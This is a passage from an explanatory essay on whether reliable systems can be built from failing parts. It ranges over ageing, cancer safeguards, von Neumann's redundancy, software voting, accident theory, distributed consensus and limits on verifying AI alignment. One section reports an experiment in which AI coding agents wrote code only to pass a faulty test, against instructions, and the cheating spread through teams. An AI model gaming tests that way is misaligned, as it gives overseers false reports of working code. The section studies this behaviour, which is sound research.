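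Some species do seem to have reached such rates. Researchers have watched hydra, small freshwater polyps, for more than four years without seeing mortality rise or reproduction fall. *DNA Repair Repertoire of the Enigmatic Hydra* attributes this to constant turnover, in which cells either keep dividing or leave the body, and estimates that a polyp's epithelial cells would divide about 300 times in four years. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* reports no sign of ageing in about 93 per cent of flowering plants. It adds that the individuals studied may have been too young to show decline, as happened with turtles, which were later found to age. *Senescence is not inevitable* cites the variety among species as evidence for the claim in its title. The claim fits what biologists have observed, but, as with Perrow's accidents, no finite record can rule out eventual decline.

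Life as a whole also avoids the double bind, since every animal alive today belongs to a line of cells that has never died out. Nelson and Masel explain this by the fact that most organisms grow a new body from a single cell each generation. Competition among sperm or pollen removes feeble cells, and competition among whole organisms removes lineages whose cells cooperate badly.

Medicine might also offer a way around the theorem. *Is Immortality Possible or Is Aging Inevitable?*, from a site that campaigns for longer lives, accepts the theorem but points out that it applies to evolution, not to periodic repairs that doctors could make. Nobody has yet shown that such repairs would work in people, but the objection is right about what the proof covers. The proof assumes that the body is maintained only by its own cells, which are all subject to the same damage.

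### Why elephants aren't riddled with cancer

People don't get vastly more cancer than mice, even though a person has roughly a thousand times as many cells and lives about thirty times as long. If every cell were equally likely to start a tumour in a given year, they would. Biologists call this Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed it out in the 1970s.

The usual explanation is that large animals have evolved more safeguards. Wallace quotes the biologist Leonard Nunney, who predicted that animals could become large and long-lived only by acquiring extra controls on cancer. Nunney's argument uses a rule that lifespan grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the number of cells, so an animal with a thousand times as many cells lives about 16 times as long.

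A simple calculation shows how much a few safeguards can reduce the risk of cancer. Suppose a small animal has 10 billion cells, and a cell becomes cancerous only if three safeguards fail in it. Each safeguard has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over the animal's lifetime. The animal would then get an average of 0.01 cancers in its lifetime. The table shows the figures for an animal that has a thousand times as many cells and lives 16 times as long, which gives its safeguards more time to fail.

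| Safeguards that must fail | Expected cancers in the large animal |
|---|---|
| 3 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.00016 |

The large animal couldn't survive with only the small one's three safeguards. Having six makes it safer than the small animal, although its risk is still above zero. The calculation assumes that safeguards fail independently. Wallace suggests they may not, because a stressful environment could increase mutations and weaken the controls on them at the same time.

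Elephants may have an extra safeguard against cancer. The gene TP53 makes a protein that responds to damaged DNA by stopping a cell from dividing or making it self-destruct. Humans inherit one copy from each parent, and people born with one defective copy have a very high risk of cancer. Abegglen and colleagues (2015) found in *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants* that elephants inherit at least 20 copies from each parent. They estimated that about 5 per cent of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. After radiation, about 15 per cent of the elephants' white blood cells self-destructed, roughly twice the human figure.

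Most of the elephant's extra copies are shortened versions of the gene, and experiments on blood cells can't show how much of the difference in cancer deaths these copies explain. Elephants also avoid some cancers by destroying cells that might have recovered, which is a mild form of the trade-off Nelson and Masel describe.

Newer studies disagree on whether the paradox holds. *Cancer Risk across Mammals* (Vincze et al., 2022) examined records of 110,148 zoo animals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying from cancer was largely independent of body size and life expectancy. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (Compton et al., 2025) used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species and found that cancer became more common as adult weight increased. *No Evidence for Peto's Paradox in Terrestrial Vertebrates* (Butler et al., 2025) also found more cancer in larger species, but less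 than expected in those that had evolved large bodies quickly, such as elephants.

These studies disagree on whether cancer risk rises with body size across species, but none finds an increase close to the thousandfold ones that cell numbers alone would suggest. Size matters more clearly within a species, where individuals share the same safeguards. In people, the risk of cancer rises by about 10 per cent for every extra 10 centimetres of height.

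### When a false alarm is the right answer

Anxiety is harder to classify, because an alarm that works properly can still sound when there is no danger. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because one that missed a real fire would be far worse.

Suppose failing to flee from a predator costs an animal 100 times as much as fleeing from nothing. If the chance of a predator is $p$, staying put has an expected cost of $100p$ and fleeing has an expected cost of $1-p$. The animal should flee whenever

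$$100p > 1 - p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{101},$$

which is about 1 per cent. Close to this threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 are false.

Now suppose the animal hears 100 loud noises, 1,000 moderate ones and 9,000 faint ones. A predator causes 20 per cent of the loud noises, 2 per cent of the moderate ones and 0.1 per cent of the faint ones.

| Flees from | False alarms | Predators missed | Total cost |
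|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Loud noises | 80 | 29 | 2,980 |
| Loud and moderate noises | 1,060 | 9 | 1,960 |
| Every noise | 10,051 | 0 | 10,051 |

The best policy gives 1,100 alarms, of which 96 per cent are false, and it still misses nine predators. No change of threshold would improve it. Wakefield would find no dysfunction, since the alarm does what natural selection favoured it for. An engineer would find 1,060 failures if the specification required each alarm to be correct, but none if it required only the lowest total loss.

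An animal that flees from every noise suffers about five times as much harm as it has to, and its alarm is badly set by either standard. An alarm that makes an animal flee only from loud noises is also badly set, though people with this kind of error are less likely to see a psychiatrist. Surroundings can also change after selection has set the threshold. If a missed threat comes to do only ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the total harm is 1,150 under the old policy, compared with 370 for fleeing only from loud noises. Wakefield would still find no dysfunction, but a person with such an alarm could suffer much needless anxiety.

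The principle explains why a healthy person should expect many false alarms. It can't show that a particular person's anxiety is healthy, because nobody knows how many times more harmful a missed threat is than a false alarm, and a large enough ratio would justify almost any amount of fear.

It also counts against Wallace's suggestion that evolved controls probably act to limit the fight-or-flight response to "real" threats. In some environments, a control that did this by suppressing every doubtful alarm would be worse than no control. In the example, an animal that waited until a predator was more likely than not to be present would never flee, and would lose 4,900.

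### Who falls ill, and why?

In his 2005 paper on mental disorders, Wallace compares them to cancer. He proposes that consciousness depends on many evolved controls, and that a disorder develops in stages as these controls fail. In his view, treatment may bring a remission but seldom a cure. He cites as evidence brain-imaging studies that found abnormal large-scale networks in schizophrenia and reduced connections between certain regions in autism. These studies show differences in the brain, but not that a control failed first. Wallace calls for experiments to test the idea and reports none. The comparison also fits some disorders poorly. For example, a few hours of gradual exposure to spiders often gives lasting relief from a fear of them.

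Wallace claims that enough exposure to a harmful environment makes dysfunction inevitable, but this is difficult to test because he doesn't say how much is enough. Koenen and colleagues, in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in the World Mental Health Surveys* (2017), found that 5.6 per cent of people who had been through a traumatic event had developed the disorder at some time in their lives. Wallace could reply that the others had not had enough exposure, but without an independent measure of "enough", this reply would fit any result.

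He also argues that genetic determinism fails, partly because an early collapse in the human population left the species with little genetic diversity. But members of a species with low genetic diversity can still differ greatly in their risk of illness. A 2018 study of Danish twins by Hilker and colleagues found that when one identical twin had schizophrenia, the other also had it in about a third of cases, compared with 7 per cent for non-identical twins. Genes therefore affect the risk of schizophrenia without fully determining who develops it. Similarly, Metcalf, Anderson and colleagues (2025) report in *How and why does aging occur?* that genetically identical individuals raised in the same environment still age very differently. They suggest that chance plays a significant part.

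Metcalf and colleagues also describe a simple model of bodily regulation that helps to separate a vulnerability everyone shares from the risk to a particular person. A quantity $G$, such as the level of a hormone, varies around its proper value $G_{eq}$:

$$G_{t+1} = G_{eq} - \beta\,(G_t - G_{eq}) + \sigma \varepsilon_t$$

At each step, the regulator overshoots by a fraction $\beta$ of the last deviation, and random disturbances $\varepsilon_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ push the value $G$ off course. The variance of $G$ is $\sigma^2/(1-\beta^2)$, which can't be zero as long as there is any noise.

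Suppose two people face the same normally distributed disturbances, with $\sigma = 1$, and each becomes unwell when $G$ is more than 3 units from its proper value. The first person's regulator overshoots by half ($\beta = 0.5$), which leaves that person unwell about 0.9 per cent of the time. The second person's overshoots by nine tenths ($\beta = 0.9$), which raises the figure to about 19 per cent. Neither can avoid illness forever, but this shared vulnerability can't explain why the second person is ill about twenty times as often as the first.

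The same distinction applies to whole populations. In a 2023 study of 29 countries, McGrath and colleagues estimated that about half of people develop at least one of 13 common mental disorders by age 75. A theory that everyone's regulation is unstable might help explain why such disorders are common, but not why the other half of people don't develop one. Explaining that difference requires evidence about genes, upbringing, current circumstances and luck.

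Wallace's advice to reduce harmful exposure also needs such evidence to justify it. The case for the advice doesn't depend on failure being inherent. In the model, halving the noise cuts the second person's time unwell from 19 per cent to about 0.9 per cent, even though the regulator is no better.

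## Can a reliable whole be built from unreliable parts?

Engineers fit an aircraft with spare computers so that disaster follows only if all of them fail. A large animal needs several safeguards against cancer for the same reason. If extra safeguards can make failure as rare as anyone likes, a reliable whole can be built from unreliable parts. The best reason to think extra safeguards can do this comes from the information theory that Wallace builds on.

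### Reliable messages over a noisy channel

Suppose a channel flips one bit in a hundred at random. A sender can transmit each bit three times and let the receiver take the majority. The receiver then gets a bit wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip, which happens about 0.03 per cent of the time. Five copies reduce this to about 0.001 per cent. But the message takes five times as long to send, and no finite number of copies brings the error rate to zero.

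Shannon's 1948 coding theorem shows that a sender can do far better by encoding long blocks together. In a block of 1,000 bits, this channel flips about ten, and there are roughly $2^{81}$ likely patterns of flips. Each transmitted block will therefore probably arrive as one of about $2^{81}$ strings. Since there are $2^{1000}$ possible strings, there is room for about $2^{919}$ different messages whose likely versions hardly overlap. This gives the channel a capacity of about 0.919 bits per transmitted bit. At any rate below that, the sender can make the chance of error as small as desired by using longer blocks, without lowering the rate.

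The drawback is that the receiver has to wait for the whole block before decoding it. This delay hardly matters for a stored photograph, but in a control loop the deviation keeps growing during the wait. Shannon's theorem also assumes that the encoder and decoder work without error.

### Computing with faulty parts

The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. In them, every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors. Von Neumann treated error as an essential part of computing and thought a proper theory of error would resemble thermodynamics. Both ideas sound like Wallace's, but von Neumann used them to ask how a designer could keep error under control.

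Without correction, errors accumulate. Suppose a memory cell stores one bit and has a chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping it in each cycle. If the bit starts out right, the chance that it is still right after $s$ cycles is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\varepsilon)^s.$$

If a stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping in each cycle, the chance that it is correct after 100 cycles is 57 per cent, only slightly better than a coin toss. Gács (1986) points out that any reliable computer therefore has to actively maintain its stored information.

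One way to do this is to keep three copies and take a vote. If each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability $3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3$. Three copies that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time give a wrong majority 0.0298 per cent of the time, a 34-fold improvement. Now suppose the voter also reverses its result with probability $\varepsilon$. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. The new error rate is

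$$\eta' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3).$$

To preserve a bit, the machine repeats the vote at every step, using the results of one round as the copies for the next. The error rate settles where $\eta' = \eta$. One solution is always $\eta = 1/2$, which means that the memory has gone. Dividing out that solution leaves a quadratic equation with the solutions

$$\eta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{1 - 6\varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}}\right).$$

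These are real and different from 1/2 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. The table shows where the error rate settles if the bit starts out correct.

| Voter's error rate | Memory's long-run error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

As in the data rate theorem, correction must remove errors faster than they accumulate. Below the threshold, the memory stays useful for any number of steps, but above it the voters eventually destroy the memory.

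The calculation requires three independent inputs for every voter, and von Neumann's first design provided them by tripling the network at every step. A computation 160 steps long would need about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many parts. The output also can't be more reliable than the last voter.

Von Neumann avoided both problems by carrying each bit on a bundle of lines. The bundle represents "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, another set of parts pushes the proportion of active lines back towards the nearer extreme. The design works only if its parts fail less than about 1.07 per cent of the time. The next table applies his formula to parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time.

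| Lines in a bundle | Chance of a malfunction per operation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100 |
| 5,000 | 6 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 20,000 | 1 in a billion billion |

Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating 200,000 times a second, would need to carry each signal on a bundle of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. With a quarter more lines in each bundle, it would run for about a year between errors.

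This is a good answer to the claim that faulty parts set a minimum error rate for the whole. The parts fail once in 200 operations, but the designer can choose any error rate above zero for the machine. A finite bundle always has some chance of malfunctioning, so the machine will eventually fail, but the designer can decide how long that is likely to take.

A proof that such machines are possible doesn't show that brains work this way. Von Neumann estimated that a brain built on this plan would need bundles of more than 20,000 lines to go 10,000 years between serious errors. Warren McCulloch, who pioneered mathematical models of neurons, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that the result disappointed von Neumann because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

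### A million steps without an error

Voting has since worked with language models, which are much less predictable components. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested it on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). In this puzzle, the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves would have less than a one in $10^{455}$ chance of finishing without a mistake.

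Meyerson and colleagues asked the model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer led by $k$ votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and a lead of three votes, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution has a 99.9 per cent chance of being free of errors. When run, the system solved the puzzle without an error. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

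The method depends on the model making different mistakes each time. In a trial that ran 10,000 positions twice, the model got no position wrong both times. In the full task, however, the first two answers were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced these joint errors. The puzzle also suits voting unusually well, because the prompt supplied a strategy that gave every position a single correct move. Many practical tasks have no agreed strategy or single right answer.

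### When parts fail for the same reason

Suppose a car has three cameras that watch the lane, and each fails 1 per cent of the time. Dirt usually blocks one camera at a time, but low sun dazzles all three. If the sun causes 5 per cent of each camera's failures, it disables all three 0.05 per cent of the time. Each camera also fails separately 0.95 per cent of the time. The majority therefore fails with a probability of about

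$$0.0005 + 3 \times 0.0095^2 \approx 0.00077,$$

or 0.077 per cent. The improvement over a single camera falls from 34-fold to 13-fold, and adding cameras hardly helps.

| Cameras | Majority fails, no shared cause | Majority fails, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.077% |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 0.051% |
| 7 | 0.000034% | 0.050% |

A common-cause failure thus restores the error floor that von Neumann removed. If the cameras share 5 per cent of their failures, adding more cameras can cut the failure rate to no less than a twentieth of a single camera's. The designer can lower the floor by replacing one or more cameras with a different kind of sensor that can detect the lane in low sun and shares no other weakness with the cameras.

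Software is an extreme case of parts failing together, because three copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. In the 1970s, engineers proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task and taking a majority vote of the outputs. They assumed that programs written independently would fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. In a million further tests, six of the programs never failed and the worst failed slightly less than 1 per cent of the time.

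But on 1,255 of those tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. One program failed 323 times, and a program from the other university failed on all of those tests. By chance, the two would be expected to fail together less than once. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. The students made the same mistakes without copying because they found the same parts of the problem difficult.

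Programs written by AI coding agents also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by different models in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on each of 429 tests, compared with 115 tests expected if failures were independent. Many programs had calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

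Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, and the average group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Voting helped much more against the worst program, which failed 10,469 times by itself, while no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removes mistakes that only one member of a group makes, but not those that two or three members share.

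### When one failure causes the next

In these experiments the programs failed together without affecting each other. Parts that can observe one another raise a different problem. Von Neumann also warned that a machine whose outputs return to its inputs may store its errors and repeat them, so his design shuffled the lines in each bundle to keep errors from reinforcing one another.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a similar effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. Among agents that used the model GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7 per cent cheated.

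Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. At the higher rate, majority voting would increase cheating instead of reducing it. If three agents each cheat 7 per cent of the time, independently, a majority cheats 1.4 per cent of the time. If each has seen an accepted cheat and cheats 94 per cent of the time, a majority cheats about 99 per cent of the time.

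Catching a cheat wasn't enough to stop it spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but other agents could still see them in the record, and 34 per cent of those agents cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see its neighbours' code, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

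Not all models have this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Because correct code always failed that test, the cheat showed other agents a method that worked and also signaled that cheating was acceptable. Vaid's results are good evidence that tests of single agents can badly underestimate how often a team will fail, but they don't show how often this happens outside the laboratory.

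### Normal accidents and high reliability

Human organisations also use backups and checks, and researchers disagree about how far these can prevent accidents. Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, and the operators cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed.

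Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, in which parts affect one another in ways operators can't easily see, with tight coupling, in which there is little slack to absorb trouble. Operators of these systems lack both the understanding and the time to contain a small fault. Perrow thought that adding backups could make matters worse, because each backup creates new interactions.

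Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others were more optimistic. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. People there can't rely on trial and error because, as *Organizing for Reliability* puts it, "the first error was the last trial". On the carriers, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches landing aircraft, and even the most junior sailor can call off a landing. Weick and colleagues found that people in these organisations look for small failures, distrust simple explanations and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge of it. On this view, an organisation can avoid the accidents that Perrow calls inevitable.

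The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the safety record of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to favour the optimists. In *The limits of safety*, he used formerly secret archives to uncover a series of close calls. Lost bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew into the Russian warning network, and Air Force officers tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. He also examined the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. The bomber was serving as a backup, keeping watch on a radar station that would warn of a Soviet attack. If it had crashed into the station, commanders could have mistaken the loss of contact with both for an attack.

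Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the close calls fit either theory, because they could show either that the United States was lucky or that its safeguards were good enough to stop each one from becoming a disaster.

### Reliable parts, unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, who also ran the 1986 programming experiment, thinks both schools define their terms too loosely. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, and airliners seldom crash. He put manufacturing in the safest category, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Leveson and her colleagues object that he rated whole industries, even though engineers can choose how tightly to couple a particular design.

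They make a similar objection to the optimists' examples. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. A sailor can safely call off a landing because the aircraft then flies into nearly empty sky, but a pilot who calls one off at a busy airport may come too close to another aircraft. The habits of carrier crews may therefore work less well elsewhere.

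Leveson and colleagues also argue that both sides confuse reliability with safety. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines. Engineers expected the signal, and the software's specification required the shutdown. No part had failed, so a backup copy of each would have behaved the same way. Voting protects against parts that depart from their specifications, so it doesn't help when the specifications are dangerous in combination.

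People disagree about backups partly because backups protect against some failures better than others. In a loosely coupled system, they work well against random breakdowns of single parts. They do little against design errors, which are Perrow's main concern, and can encourage people to take risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, its second set of rubber seals gave officials some reassurance, which contributed to their decision to launch in cold weather. The first seal's failure then led to the second's.

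### What evidence could separate the theories?

Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from its accident record, which would make his theory circular. To avoid this, engineers who don't know the accident records could rate individual designs for complexity and coupling. Researchers could then compare accident rates per flight or per year among systems with similar hazards. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents in the complex, tightly coupled designs, even when equally careful people run them.

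To test the optimists' claim, researchers would need to compare organisations that use the same design but manage it differently. They would also need to include organisations with poor records, since these may follow the same practices as the successful ones. Many hospitals have tried to copy high reliability organisations, and *Safety III* reports limited progress in reducing preventable harm to patients. But without comparable hospitals that did not adopt the practices, this can't show whether the practices work.

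Both predictions could be true, because good management might reduce accidents in every design without making the designs equally safe. The size of each effect would then matter most. If good management made complex, tightly coupled plants as safe as simple ones, Perrow would be wrong about what organisations can achieve. If they still had many more accidents, he would have a strong case for changing their design or closing them.

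Sixty years without an accidental nuclear explosion show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the annual risk, if constant, was below about 5 per cent. Near misses are more common, so researchers could record what prevented a disaster in each one. Cases where a planned safeguard worked would support the optimists, and cases where only luck prevented a disaster would support Perrow. At Thule, the bomber missed the radar station by luck.

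Researchers can rebuild a team of AI agents a dozen times to see how its design affects failures, which they can't do with a nuclear plant. Vaid varied how the agents in the 256-agent networks were connected. Cheating reached 34 per cent where an agent's neighbours were seldom connected to one another, and 26 per cent where they usually were. With only 12 networks, the experiment was too small to show whether the arrangement caused the difference. A larger experiment could show this, though researchers would still have to check whether the result applied to people.

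## When does an impossibility theorem bear on a real system?

Accident records can be evidence against a theory like Perrow's, but they can't refute a correct mathematical proof. Someone who doubts that a proof matters in practice has to ask whether what it proves about a mathematical model also holds for the real system. Five checks cover most of the usual objections.

1. How many cases does the result cover? A proof that every system fails on some input is compatible with that input almost never occurring, as with the diagonal argument about hallucination.
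2. Does the result need unlimited time or size? Control over a link that loses messages is certain to fail eventually, but the wait can be billions of years.
3. Do the assumptions fit the system? Bode's integral, for example, doesn't apply to a nonlinear controller.
4. Would a slightly weaker requirement escape the result? The X-29 flew under a relaxed specification.
5. Does the result apply equally to people? If so, it gives no reason to prefer a person to a machine.

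A theorem that fails one of these checks can still matter. For example, a rare bad input is a serious problem if an adversary can find it.

### Agreement among computers that may crash

A bank may keep the same records on several computers. When a customer transfers money, the computers must either all record the transfer or all discard it, even if one crashes halfway through. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if one computer may crash and the computers are asynchronous, meaning that there is no limit on how slowly a computer runs or a message travels.

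Under the theorem's assumptions, the computers have no synchronised clocks and can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one. The other assumptions make the task easier than it is in reality. Every message arrives intact, at most one computer crashes, and only one computer has to reach a decision.

The proof shows that unlucky timing can keep both decisions possible for ever, so the system never settles on one.

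1. Some starting position is open. Suppose every one were settled. Take one that leads to "record" and another that leads to "discard", and change the first into the second one computer's vote at a time. At some point, changing a single vote reverses the outcome. But if that computer crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the two positions apart and must decide the same way in both.
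2. From an open position, the network can always deliver any given message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system open. If it couldn't, there would be two positions one step apart in which delivering the message settled the outcome in opposite ways. If that step and the delivery involve different computers, their order makes no difference, so the two outcomes can't be opposite. If they involve the same computer, the others must be able to decide without it, in case it has crashed. They can't know which of the two positions they are in, so their decision would be wrong in one of them.
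3. The network can therefore serve each computer in turn, always delivering its oldest message, without the system ever becoming settled.

No computer crashes in this endless run, and every message arrives. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow such a run, because the computers must always be able to decide with one of them missing.

The theorem shows that such a run exists but not that it is likely, since the timing would have to be exactly wrong at every stage, forever. The theorem also allows a protocol under which the computers never make conflicting decisions, as long as they may sometimes wait. It would also apply to a committee that votes by post with no deadline, if one member might die without the others finding out.

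Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result doesn't show that such problems can't be "solved" in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1, and both approaches worked. *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, a survey of the first two decades of this research, adds two more ways around the result: failure detectors, which report suspected crashes, and stronger tools for synchronising the computers.

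### Tossing a coin

In *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, Ben-Or (1983) responded to an early version of the proof by letting the computers make random choices. With three computers, one of which may crash, each round goes as follows.

1. Each computer sends its vote to all three and waits until it has two votes.
2. If the two votes match, it sends a message backing that value. Otherwise it sends a message backing neither. It then waits for two of these second messages.
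3. If both messages back the same value, the computer decides on it. If only one does, the computer votes for that value in the next round. If neither does, it tosses a coin to choose its next vote.

Two values can't both have backing in the same round, because each would need two of the three votes. If one computer decides, it has received backing from two computers, and any other computer that completes the round must have received a message from at least one of them. All the computers still running therefore vote the same way in the next round and reach the same decision.

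If all three computers toss coins, the results match one time in four, and the next round then produces a decision. If every undecided round went like this, the chance of still having no match would be about 0.3 per cent after 20 rounds and one in three trillion after 100. An endless run is still possible, but its probability is zero, whereas eventual failure was certain in the theorem about lost messages. Ben-Or proved that the probability of an endless run is zero even if an opponent who can see everything controls the timing, as long as a majority of the computers keep running.

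However, "eventually" can again be a long time. With eleven computers, of which five may crash, an opponent can ensure that every computer receives a dissenting vote whenever one exists. The coins then produce agreement only if all eleven match, which happens once in 1,024 rounds. With 51 computers, it happens about once in a million billion. Ben-Or conceded that the average number of rounds may grow exponentially, but showed that it stays constant if the number of possible crashes grows no faster than the square root of the number of computers. Other researchers later found more efficient methods. Aguilera and Toueg (2012), in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*, still call the original the simplest and most elegant.

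### Waiting for the network to recover

The other way around the theorem relies on real networks delivering most messages promptly. An engineer could set a time limit and treat any computer that misses it as crashed. But if the limit is too short, the system may soon count every computer as faulty.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, designed protocols that work under either of two much weaker assumptions: delays have an unknown limit, or a known limit applies only after some unknown moment. In practice, the limit has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish. Before the limit takes effect, the computers may make no progress, but they never make conflicting decisions, however badly the network performs.

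To tolerate $t$ crashes, these protocols need $2t + 1$ computers, so five computers can tolerate two crashes. Any two groups of three out of the five share at least one member, which helps prevent two groups from deciding differently. If faulty computers can behave arbitrarily, or even maliciously, the protocols need $3t + 1$ computers, or seven for two faults. DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007) credits this work with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

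A deterministic protocol still needs some guarantee about timing. Dwork and colleagues cite a proof that one crash can again prevent agreement if there is no limit on message delays, or no limit on how much faster one computer runs than another. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, worked out which timing guarantees are needed.

This workaround also requires a system that can wait. A bank can usually delay a transfer for a few seconds, but a driver entering a bend can't delay steering. A protocol that is always safe for a database could therefore be fatal in a control loop.

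### No test works for all programs

Undecidability is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on crashes or timing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about what programs do. As Valmari (2013) states it in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, no test can determine whether the function a program computes has a given property if at least one computable function has that property and at least one doesn't.

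A short argument shows why. Suppose someone sells a tester that can tell whether any given program will ever send money. To find out whether program $P$ stops on input $x$, a customer writes a new program with two steps:

1. Run $P$ on $x$ in a sealed part of the computer, where it can't send money.
2. Send one pound.

The new program sends money if and only if $P$ stops. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve. The same argument works for other kinds of behaviour. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* uses a similar one to show that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will reach a given state.

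*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). It concludes that no procedure can decide whether an AI able to run any program has a given alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. It also notes that the theorem covers only a program's behaviour, not its description. For example, it is easy to check whether the description has at most 100 states.

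Real computers have limited memory, so in principle a tester could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even one kilobyte of memory has about $10^{2466}$ possible states, so a task that limited memory makes possible can still take far too long. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, like the parcel problem. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, which rule out a fast general procedure but don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

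### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use an argument from this family to show that no AI system can have all three qualities in their title. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may output "don't know", trusted if people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

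Let $A$ be an AI system that judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that gives its own code to $A$. The program runs forever if $A$ outputs that it always stops, and otherwise stops at once.

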